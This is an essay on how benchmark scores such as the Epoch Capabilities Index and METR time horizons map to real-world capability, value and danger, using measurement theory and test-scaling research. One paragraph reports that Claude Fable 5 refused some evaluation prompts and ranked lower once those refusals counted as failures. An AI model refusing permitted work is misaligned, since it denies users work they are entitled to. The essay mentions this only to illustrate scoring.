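# From benchmark scores to real-world importance: the unknown mapping and its effect on AI forecasts

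## What benchmark scores measure and what people want to know

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. People often use benchmark scores to argue about how fast AI is improving, and as a starting point for forecasting when AI will take over some kind of work or become dangerous. Scores are decent evidence of which of two systems is better at the test, but they don't show how much more the better system can do elsewhere, because nobody knows how scores map to practical capability, economic value or danger. Researchers have measured this mapping at a few scattered points at most.

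Two well-known charts of the same period illustrate the difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The best ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI estimates the slope at 14 points a year, using data as of 1 September 2026. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the non-profit AI evaluator METR updates as it tests new models, plots each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The time horizon has grown exponentially, so on a linear axis the last few models are far above all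 earlier ones.

Between Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the ECI rose about 3%, from 150 to 155, while the 50% time horizon more than doubled, from 293 minutes to 719. The straight line on the ECI chart suggests that AI improves by the same amount every year, while the exponential on the time horizon chart suggests that each year's gain is much larger than the last. These cannot both be true of the same quantity.

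The data behind the charts are largely consistent, though. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, 14 points a year makes 2.8 doublings a year, or one every four months or so. The same models should therefore produce a straight line in ECI points and an exponential in time horizon. Both trends also sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90% for the ECI, from April, and at 40% for the time horizon, from October.

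### Percentages, index points and hours

Most benchmark results begin as percentages. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. Its worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems briefly, and the metric is exact match, so the score is the share of answers that match the key. This metric gives full marks for an answer remembered from training data and none for good reasoning with a slip in the last line.

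The same model can earn very different scores depending on the benchmark, the model's settings and the scoring rule. In the data that Epoch AI uses to illustrate the index, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style problems, so neither score alone measures its mathematical ability. In the same data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% on OTIS Mock AIME without extended thinking and 58% when allowed a large amount of it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news report from June 2026, describes tests of Claude Fable 5, which refused some prompts. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when another Anthropic model answered those prompts in its place, but its rank dropped significantly when evaluators counted the refusals as failures.

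The ECI exists because the top systems eventually all score so high on any single benchmark that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI estimates that this tends to happen within one to three years. The index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale with a statistical model, and the units depend a good deal on that model's assumptions. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 because that gave a convenient range. An ECI of 150 therefore has no meaning alone, but a reader can translate it back into expected percentages on particular tests. The index measures a general tendency to do well on benchmarks, so a highly specialised model can get a low value while being very good in its own field.

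A time horizon is given in hours and minutes, which makes it easier to picture but also easier to misread. METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to those human times. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long an AI agent works on them, and an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. An agent's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

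The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the hard ones are running out. When METR (2026) released its current suite in January, it said it had relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do. Since May, its chart has carried a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, had reported both fast progress and growing difficulty in measuring it.

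### From the score to the ability, and from the ability to the world

Getting from a benchmark score to something people care about takes two steps. The first is from the score to the ability the test is meant to measure, such as from a GSM8K percentage to skill at mathematical reasoning. The second is from that ability to its consequences, such as whether an accountant can leave the quarterly figures to an AI model or whether a firm saves money.

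Inferences can fail at either step, from score to ability or from ability to consequences. Bean and colleagues give an example of the first. Students sit the AIME, an American competition exam, without calculators, so its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that borrows those problems would not predict how a language model copes with larger numbers, which such models struggle with. The second step fails mostly because work differs from tests. METR describes its own tasks as "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour. They are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and a lot of prior context. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks.

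In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. GSM8K's problems, for example, require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests that some were trained on the originals. Bean and colleagues still judge it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but a claim about "logical reasoning" in general would require a much larger inference from the scores.

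In their wider review, led from Oxford, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks and found a weakness in at least one area in nearly every paper. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence for construct validity, and fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it may miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review. There is no obvious reason to expect those to be more valid, but the review's figures don't show whether they are.

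Some notation helps from here on. Write s for a score, g(s) for the ability that the score points to, and h for the function from ability to some outcome of interest. The mapping is the two steps together:

f(s) = h(g(s))

Two models with the same score can differ in price, speed and the kinds of mistakes they make, so a model's score doesn't exactly determine its outcome. It is better to read f(s) as the average outcome for models with score s in a given use.

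People usually assume that f is monotonic, which means that a higher score never corresponds to less capability. This is plausible for large gaps and averages but doubtful for two models a point apart. If one system can do everything that another can and more, it should score at least as high on a sensible test and be at least as useful to whoever runs it. But a specialised model can beat a higher-scoring generalist at its speciality, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are.

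Even where it holds, it is a weak assumption. Suppose that a score of 40% goes with an outcome worth 10 units, and a score of 80% with one worth 30. All three of these invented mappings respect the order:

| Score | Even gains | Late gains | Early gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 29 |
| 80% | 30 | 30 | 30 |

When scores rise from 40% to 60%, the outcome may have doubled, hardly moved, or nearly tripled, depending on which column is right. The effect of the next 20 points is just as uncertain. Because the scores are the same in every column, finding out which column is right requires measuring the outcome itself.

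### Order, distance and proportion

Statisticians have long had terms for the problem with the table. The numbers on an ordinal scale give only the order of things. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal because they don't show whether the winner won by a stride or a lap.

On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale, so the rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same size as the rise from 20 °C to 30 °C. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero is a convention. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F, and the first number is no longer double the second. A ratio scale also has a true zero. A sprinter who takes 20 seconds takes twice as long as one who takes 10, whether the times are in seconds or minutes.

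Measurement scales differ in how their numbers can be changed without losing information. On an ordinal scale, any increasing function can be applied to the numbers. On an interval scale, x can be replaced by ax + b, where a is positive, and on a ratio scale only by ax. "Model A is better than model B" therefore needs only an ordinal scale. "AI improved more this year than last year" compares two differences, so it needs an interval scale, and "twice as capable" needs a ratio scale.

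Percentage scores are a ratio scale of problems solved, which can be mistaken for a ratio scale of ability. A model that scores 80% has solved twice as many problems as one that scores 40%, but it does not necessarily have twice the ability. If we know only that f is monotonic, the scores can rank models by ability or value but cannot show how far apart they are. Epoch AI makes a stronger claim for the ECI, that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This would make the index an interval scale of general capability, though Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. The claim of equal intervals depends on the statistical model behind the index and is contested.

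Hours are a ratio scale, but they measure human working time, not difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined how the two are related, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are barely harder for AI than the shorter ones. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Taking logarithms does not fix this, because equal multiples of human time don't correspond to equal steps in difficulty either.

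### What "important in the real world" can mean

People who ask whether a higher benchmark score matters may mean usefulness on a task, economic value, or capacity for harm. Each of these outcomes may have its own mapping from scores, and a curve that fits one is poor evidence about the shape of the others.

Usefulness on a task is the easiest to test directly. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The two models are 7.5 ECI points apart, so the pilot gives one data point on how a difference in ECI translates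 into usefulness on one task.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the organisation's standard for an employee. This doesn't contradict the pilot, because a model can speed up a person a great deal and still be unable to replace one. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) goes further. It uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of the time-horizon chart greatly overstate the length of real research task that AI can complete.

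Economic value is the money that the help earns or saves somebody. It depends on usefulness and many other things. A faster script is worth a lot to a laboratory that runs it every day, but almost nothing to one that will run it once. If a person still has to check every line of the result, the saving is smaller. Firms also have to buy the system and rearrange work around it, and benchmark scores don't measure any of this.

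Capacity for harm may relate to benchmark scores differently again, because an attacker can often try many times and needs to succeed only once. Suppose an attack works on 1% of attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success after n tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. A bookkeeping program that got 1% of its entries right would be useless, so the same low score could mean no value in one use and serious danger in another. This calculation depends heavily on independence, however. When METR tested GPT-5, the agent failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks. If attacks followed the same pattern, an attacker would gain nothing by retrying that third.

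## What can be concluded when only the order of scores is reliable

Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and the three models score 20%, 40% and 60% on the same benchmark. On a chart, the scores form a straight line. Whether capability also rose in a straight line depends on the mapping from score to capability, and many different mappings never reverse the order of the three models. Here are four of them:

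| | Score itself, s | Odds, s/(1 − s) | Square root, √s | Only above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 (20%) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Year 2 (40%) | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Year 3 (60%) | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Gain, year 1 to 2 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Gain, year 2 to 3 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 1 |

Each column has its own units, so values can be compared only within a column. If capability equals the score, progress is steady. If it equals the odds, the second gain is twice the first. If it equals the square root of the score, the second gain is about three quarters of the first. If capability requires a score above 50%, there is none until the third year.

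Each shape is plausible for some kind of work. The score is a fair measure when every task has the same value and failures do no harm. For example, a program that drafts replies to customers saves about three times as much typing at 60% as at 20%, provided that staff can immediately recognize and discard the bad drafts.

The odds of success are a better measure when failures are the main concern. They give the number of successes per failure, which is also the average number of successes before a failure if attempts are independent. The third model completes 1.5 tasks on average before somebody has to step in. A system at 99% completes 99, and one at 99.9% completes 999, so those last 0.9 points add about nine times as much as all the progress before them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of an autopilot, for which perhaps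 only the last fraction of a percent of reliability matters and anything less is equally useless. By that standard, none of the three models is useful, and the straight line on the chart covers three years without any gain in usefulness.

His opposite case is scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative and a better hit rate is a bonus. The square root mapping partly captures this, since a score of 1% already gives a tenth of the value of a perfect score. In real discovery, low scores may be worth even more, because a laboratory that can easily check candidates needs only one of them to work. A licensing exam with a pass mark of 50% is an example of the threshold mapping, since someone who scores 51% gets the same licence as someone who scores 90%, while anyone below 50% gets none.

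### Claims that hold under every increasing mapping

Suppose we know only that a higher score always means more capability. Some common claims about progress need nothing more than this, while others depend on the shape of the mapping:

| Holds whatever the shape | Depends on the shape |
|---|---|
| The third model is better than the second | The third model is twice as good as the second |
| The leader reached this level in March | AI is halfway to that level |
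| The rival is nine months behind | The rival is a little way behind in capability |
| The rival's lag has shrunk to four months | Progress is accelerating |
| The median model has improved | The average model has improved |

By definition, f preserves the order of scores, so if a is greater than b, then f(a) is greater than f(b). This means f also preserves the date on which a level is first reached. Suppose the leading developer's best score first reaches 40% in March. The score is at least 40% exactly when capability is at least f(40%), so capability also first reaches f(40%) in March, however much that capability is worth.

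Lags between developers can be measured in months without knowing how scores map to real-world importance. If the leader reaches 40% in March and a rival reaches it in December, the lag is nine months under every increasing mapping, because rescaling the scores doesn't change the dates. If the leader then reaches 60% the following March and the rival does so that July, the lag has fallen to four months, and the rival has gone from 40% to 60% in seven months, compared with the leader's twelve. None of these conclusions depends on how large the gap between 40% and 60% is in real-world importance.

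The level has to be defined by a score or a reference model, such as "as good as last year's best model". We can't use the chart to date a level such as "good enough to replace an accountant" until somebody finds out which score corresponds to it. One such measurement is enough to date that level, but we learn little from it about the shape of the rest of the mapping.

These claims are slightly weaker if the mapping has flat stretches, where a higher score doesn't mean greater capability. Under the 50% threshold, for example, models scoring 20% and 40% are equally capable. A higher score therefore shows only that a model is no worse, and a rival whose score is months behind may be just as capable.

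Claims about size fail because an increasing mapping can put the middle of three models anywhere between the other two. For any three scores a < b < c and any number p strictly between 0 and 1, setting f(a) = 0, f(b) = p and f(c) = 1 and joining these points with straight lines gives an increasing mapping. It puts the middle model a fraction p of the way from the first to the last. We therefore cannot tell from the order of the scores whether the middle model is halfway, or whether the second leap was bigger, which requires p to be below one half. We also cannot tell whether progress accelerated, which is the same condition when the models are a year apart. In the example, p is one half for the score itself, one third for the odds and 0.57 for the square root.

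An increasing mapping can also change the shape of a whole trend. For example, we can replace each score with the date on which the best model first reached it. As long as the best score keeps rising, this mapping is increasing, and it makes AI progress a straight line, at exactly one year per year. Applying another increasing function to those dates can produce an exponential or a plateau. The curvature of a chart of scores is therefore evidence about the curvature of capability only if there is some reason to prefer one mapping.

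Comparisons of averages are unreliable for a related reason. If three models score 20%, 40% and 60%, the average of the lowest and highest scores equals the middle score. When the scores are converted to odds, that average is 0.88, above the middle model's 0.67. With square roots, it is 0.61, below the middle model's 0.63. Rescaling can therefore reverse a claim that one group of models is better on average than another, even though it preserves the order of the individual models.

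Replacing scores with ranks doesn't help, because ranks depend on how many models are released. Lewis imagines a company that holds back a much stronger model for several months. If it releases the model all at once, the ranking rises by one place. If it releases a hundred small upgrades along the way, the ranking rises by a hundred places, even though the final model is the same.

### The assumption of a single ability

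Even the claims about order and dates rest on assumptions, including that the same mapping applies to everyone. If the rival trained heavily on problems like those in the benchmark, its 40% reflects less ability than the leader's 40%, and its true lag is longer than nine months.

Another assumption is that there is a single ability in which systems can be ahead or behind. Lizka Vaintrob gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems grouped into tiers by difficulty. One system solves about 40% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 20% in Tier 4, while another solves 60% in the lower tiers but only 5% in Tier 4. She thought the Google models Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro looked roughly like this. Which system ranks higher at mathematics depends on how much weight each tier gets. A rival could likewise be nine months behind in coding but two months ahead in reading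 images, in which case it has no single lag.

Many comparisons can still be made. AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and when one model leads on every test that matters for a job, the weights given to those tests don't change the result. The weights decide the result when the comparison is close.

### Why mixed sets of tasks have no natural unit

A typical benchmark is a set of assorted tasks with a rule for adding up the results. Vaintrob's main argument is that designers stretch some parts of the scale and compress others when they choose which tasks to include.

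Suppose the original benchmark has 100 problems, and the three yearly models solve 20, 40 and 60 of them. The designers then add another 100 problems that only the third model can solve. The scores become 10%, 20% and 80%. The two gains were equal before, but now the second is six times the first, even though the models and their order haven't changed.

FrontierMath had about 300 problems when Vaintrob wrote, so a jump of 20 points meant about 60 newly solved problems. The model might have improved broadly at mathematics, or the 60 problems might be so similar that it solved them all after learning one missing skill. The score would be the same either way. Finding out which happened requires looking at the problems themselves, which means using the benchmark as a collection of test cases rather than as a measuring scale. Vaintrob also thinks it would be silly to read a score of 50% as "halfway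 to automating mathematics", since the problems weren't chosen to be equal steps towards that.

She doubts that combining many benchmarks would average out the distortions. Designers tend to build tests that separate the models available at the time, so the same distortion can appear in all of them. She suggests that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend may be worth about three independent pieces of evidence.

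She is less concerned about direct estimates of real-world quantities, such as time horizons, the profits an AI agent makes, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and how much faster people work with AI. Measuring these takes more resources, but nobody has to invent the unit. She also accepts toy measures whose units belong to the activity, such as Elo ratings in chess, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64% at any level of play, counting a draw as half a win. She is somewhat less critical of unusually careful task sets such as OpenAI's GDPval, in which graders compare AI and human results on a sample of knowledge work without knowing which is which.

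But a natural unit measures only its own quantity. The best chess programs now never lose to a human, and Lewis doubts that this makes them infinitely better at chess. He makes a similar objection to reading hours of time horizon as amounts of capability. He thinks the distances between scores mean nothing unless the steps from score to ability and from ability to what people care about are both nearly exact. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call that person 50% better. Comparing their odds of answering correctly would make the first person 2.25 times as good, which is no more believable.

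Sprinting comes close to this standard, because a time over 100 metres is nearly what people mean by being fast. Football doesn't meet it, even though running speed helps a footballer and can be measured in metres per second. The French midfielder Zinedine Zidane was far better than an ordinary professional, but he didn't run ten times faster, and nobody knows how many metres per second equal a given amount of footballing ability.

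### How education researchers dealt with the same problem

Researchers who study school tests have argued about this for decades. Many tests rely on item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. A common version is:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the pupil's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how steeply the success rate rises with ability. The data don't fix the spacing between abilities, even though estimates of θ look like thermometer readings. For example, if three pupils with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 face a question with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, their chances of success are 27%, 50% and 73%. If we replace abilities and difficulty with their exponentials, the pupils have abilities of 1, 2.7 and 7.4 and the question has difficulty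 2.7. Dividing ability by the sum of ability and difficulty then gives the same chances of success, but the abilities are no longer evenly spaced.

The two versions make the same prediction for every pupil, so no set of answers could distinguish them. But the pupils are evenly spaced in one version, and in the other the upper gap is 2.7 times the lower.

Lord (1975), in *The ‘ability’ scale in item characteristic curve theory*, used this freedom. In six sets of test data, he found that harder questions also tended to have higher discrimination. He called this an "unpleasant situation" and removed it by transforming the ability scale, so this apparent property of the questions depended on the choice of scale. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, credit him with the general point that any strictly increasing transformation of ability can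 fit the data equally well, and report that most specialists accept it.

Some specialists disagree. *Test Scaling and Value Added* (2012) describes a literature full of contradictory statements and holds that item response theory can give interval scales under the right conditions. The best candidate is the Rasch model, in which every question has the same discrimination. An extra unit of ability then adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds of success on every question, easy or hard. Data can be tested for this regularity, but using the logarithm of the odds as the unit, rather than the odds themselves, is still a choice. On the logarithmic scale, the three yearly models are at −1.39, −0.41 and 0.41, so the second gain is smaller than the first. In plain odds, the second gain is twice as large as the first. Lewis also objects that even a perfect Rasch scale would measure how well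 someone answers the questions, which may not be linear in the ability behind the answers.

Bond and Lang tested how much the choice of scale matters in a dispute about the gap in reading scores between Black and white American children. The economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt had found that the gap was modest when children entered kindergarten and widened sharply over the next few years. Bond and Lang looked for rescalings that kept the order of the scores but made the gap grow as much, or as little, as possible.

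They illustrate this with four imaginary children and three skills that children learn in sequence. At first, one Black child has none of the skills and the other has two, while one white child has one skill and the other has two. Depending on how much each skill counts, the gap between the group averages can be anything from 0 to about 1.15 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the scores are). A year later, every child has learned exactly one more skill. If all skills count equally, the gap is unchanged, but other weights can make it grow from 0 to 1.15 or shrink from 1.15 to 0.

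The results from two national surveys of children were nearly as unstable. All figures are in standard deviations:

| Survey and scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade |
|---|---|---|
| Children of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, original scale | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Same survey, scale with least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Same survey, scale with most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Early Childhood Longitudinal Study, original scale | 0.40 | 0.75 |
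| Same study, scale with least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Same study, scale with most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 |

In the survey of youth, the gap more than doubles on the original scale but almost disappears on another. The most extreme scales look odd because they treat most neighbouring scores as nearly equal and put large jumps between the rest. Bond and Lang point out that such scales could still be right, since young children may differ in only a few skills, such as recognising letters and recognising words.

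When the scales were instead chosen to best link earlier test results with later ones, the gap grew by 0.26 standard deviations in the Early Childhood study and shrank by about 0.05 in the survey of youth. This reasonable rule for choosing a scale narrowed the range of results a lot, but the direction of the change still differed between the two datasets.

### Anchoring scores to later outcomes

Economists had already proposed anchoring, which gives a test score a unit by relating it to an outcome that already has one. Schennach, Heckman and Cunha (2007) used it in *Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation* because any monotonic transformation of a test score is also a valid test score. Cunha and Heckman (2008) used effects on adult outcomes to set the scale for children's skills, because test scores and changes in them "have no natural metric".

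In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang (2013) replaced each test score with the average number of years of education that children with that score, in that grade, eventually completed. If children who score 11 go on to complete 10.6 years on average, and those who score 12 complete 10.8, the step from 11 to 12 is worth 0.2 years.

Measurement error makes the gap in predicted education between the groups look too small. A child's score depends partly on luck, so the average education of children with a given score is closer to the average for all children than it would be with a perfect test. If the test were pure noise, every score would predict the same amount of education, and the gap would vanish. Bond and Lang used each child's earlier test results to estimate the size of this effect, then enlarged the gap to correct for it. The uncorrected gap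 started small and grew quickly, but the corrected gap was roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade, at about 0.7 years of education in reading and close to a full year in maths.

That answer is much more definite than a range running from growth to near-disappearance, but it depends on the outcome used as the anchor. Anchoring to wages counts an extra $1,000 the same for everyone, while anchoring to the logarithm of wages counts an extra 10% the same. Bond and Lang regard the choice as essentially a judgment about welfare. A constant gap also doesn't show that schools have no effect. A low score in kindergarten may predict poor schooling later, in which case the score's anchored value already includes the effect of that schooling.

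The method also needs people who took the test long enough ago for their outcomes to be known. With AI, outcomes can be known within months, but prices, tools and users' habits change in that time, so an old anchor may no longer be accurate.

### How far common sense narrows the range

Some increasing mappings are more plausible than others. Lewis concedes that people can often rank the sizes of the gaps between things as well as the things themselves. Most would agree that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and that the second gap is much larger than the first. Measurement theorists call a scale with this extra information an ordered metric scale. Judgments about the sizes of gaps rule out extreme rescalings. For instance, AI capability is surely closer to linear in Epoch AI's index than in the index raised to the power of 250.

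How much this helps depends on how many gaps people can compare. Suppose everyone agrees that the third yearly model improved on the second by at least as much as the second improved on the first. Then the second model is at most halfway from the first to the third. This rules out the square root, but steady progress, doubling gains and the sudden jump at 50% all remain possible.

We can now add a still older model, from the year before the first. If everyone also agrees that its gap to the first model was no larger than the gap between the first and the second, and that these two gaps together were at least as large as the latest one, then the latest gain must be between one and two times the previous gain. This also excludes the sudden jump, and puts the second model between a third and half of the way from the first to the third. With enough reliable comparisons of this kind, an ordered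 metric scale comes close to an interval scale.

The comparisons that narrow the range most are also the hardest for people to make. Lewis asks whether the democratic gap between China and Turkey is larger than the one between Turkey and Norway, and the answer isn't obvious. For AI models released a few months apart, people would have to compare many gaps of similar size, often between models with different strengths. Lewis thinks that a scale has to be almost exactly right before its distances are useful, and that being better than an absurd alternative isn't enough.

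This standard seems too strict for some purposes. Bond and Lang quote the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who thought in 1966 that treating test scores as equally spaced usually did little harm in rough studies of how one thing relates to another, but was a much more serious problem in studies of changes in scores. So a researcher can probably use benchmark scores to check whether better models tend to save more time, but needs much more than the scores to claim that progress sped up last year. Vaintrob says she doesn't know how warped real benchmarks are. Her impression is that they don't jump or flatten at the same times, which would be surprising if they were all evenly spaced measures of one ability, but she calls this weak evidence.

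One reader of Lewis's essay replied that measuring temperature isn't simple either. Thermometers that rely on different physical effects can give the same readings at 0 °C and 100 °C but different ones in between, and a degree near absolute zero is far harder to remove than a degree at room temperature. Engineers deal with this by choosing the outcome they need, finding something they can measure, and continually checking whether one predicts the other. The reader thought AI might be even more complex, but recommended the same approach, with narrow questions in place of general capability. Lewis had also discussed thermometers, and pointed out that mercury and alcohol both expand almost evenly, so early temperature scales differed only slightly, whereas some measures of AI show progress as a straight line and others as an exponential.

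Another reader argued that Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons express the same thing in different units. Lewis largely agrees, but being able to convert between two measures doesn't show which, if either, is linear in capability. A third reader said that basically everyone who works on these metrics shares Lewis's view, and called revenue "a pretty nice number". Revenue is measured in dollars, which people care about, but a meaningful unit doesn't make a trend safe to extrapolate. The same reader noted that extrapolating Anthropic's revenue would have it equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

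## Whether capability indexes and time horizons have a real unit

Epoch AI converts test results into index points, and METR converts them into hours of human work. Both conversions use the S-shaped curve from school testing. Working through the conversions shows how much of each unit comes from the test results and how much from assumptions.

### How Epoch AI turns scores into points

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind the ECI. It has one equation:

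score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The left side is the share of benchmark b that AI model m gets right. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's discrimination, or slope. The logistic curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. It is the link function here, the assumed curve between latent ability and success. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a slightly better model scores much higher, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that the benchmark will saturate quickly.

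This is the equation from school testing with a whole benchmark in place of each question. Ho and colleagues made that change because results for individual questions are often unavailable. As a side effect, arbitrarily splitting a benchmark in two would roughly double its weight.

Turning the equation around gives the distance between a model and a benchmark:

C_m − D_b = ln(s / (1 − s)) / α_b

Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1. A model that scores 27% has odds of 0.37, and the natural logarithm of 0.37 is about −1, so the model is one unit below the benchmark. A model that scores 88% has odds of 7.3, and the logarithm of 7.3 is about 2, so it is two units above. The two models are therefore three units apart.

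In the data for Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 nano scored 8% on FrontierMath and had an index value of 138.8, while GPT-5 mini scored 19% and had 142.0. The log-odds of these scores are −2.44 and −1.45, a gap of 0.99, and the index values are 3.15 points apart. Judging by this pair alone, FrontierMath's slope would be about 0.315 per index point, and a model would need an ECI of about 146.6 to score 50%.

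The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown in advance, but we can estimate them together if some models take more than one benchmark. Suppose models A and B score 50% and 73% on an easy benchmark, while B and C score 27% and 50% on a harder one. If both slopes are 1, B is one unit above A and C is one unit above B. That puts C two units above A, although they never took the same benchmark. If the harder benchmark instead has a slope of 2, C is only half a unit above B. Scores from more models on both benchmarks would show which slope is right, because two models one unit apart on the easy benchmark should also be one unit apart on the harder one.

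Ho and colleagues applied this method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them together to minimize the gap between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The public index now uses 41 benchmarks, and new results can slightly change the values of old models.

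The best fit isn't unique, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues chose one fit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. One unit on their scale is therefore the gain in capability that multiplies a model's odds on WinoGrande by 2.7.

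The public index uses two reference models instead, with Epoch AI setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the paper, these models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so 0.84 units become 20 points:

ECI ≈ 130 + 23.8 × (C_m − 1.81)

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 in the paper, which converts to 125. After a refit with newer results, its score in Epoch AI's September 2026 data was 126.2.

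The two reference models fix the zero and the average size of a point, but not whether the points are evenly spaced.

### Why the curve decides the spacing

The spacing comes from the link function. Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped line, on which the score rises in proportion to capability until it reaches 100%. Here is how far apart each curve puts two models on a benchmark with a slope of 1:

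| Rise in score | Logistic curve | Clipped line |
|---|---|---|
| 8% to 19% | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 50% to 61% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 88% to 99% | 2.60 | 0.11 |

The columns use different units, so gains can be compared only within a column. All three gains are equal on the clipped line, but on the logistic curve the gain at the top is nearly six times the one in the middle.

The data hardly distinguish the two curves. The clipped line has an R² (the share of variation in scores that the curve explains) of 0.8683, compared with 0.8641 for the logistic curve, but the logistic curve does slightly better on two other standard measures of fit. Results near 0% and 100% could in principle show which curve is better, as they did in chess. Chess ratings switched from a normal curve to a logistic one because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. According to Lewis's *General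 capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, AI results at the extremes are too noisy to distinguish the curves this way.

Lewis considers this choice relatively minor, because most reasonable curves would change the gaps between neighbouring models but keep the broad trend. To show this, he notes that the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks. But a correlation that high is compatible with large changes in pace, since a line whose slope doubles halfway along has a correlation of about 0.99 with a straight one.

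He is more worried about the statistical model's assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. Without this assumption, the fit cannot separate a change in AI from a change in the tests. For example, AI progress could be slowing, but scores would keep rising as quickly as before if each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability.

When a reader asked Lewis why he doubted the shared shape, he replied that he saw no obvious reason for chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks to follow the same curve, and that some benchmarks in Epoch AI's plots look more S-shaped than others. He also said that the data are too sparse to identify the true shapes. The assumption is doubtful, but nobody has shown how wrong it is.

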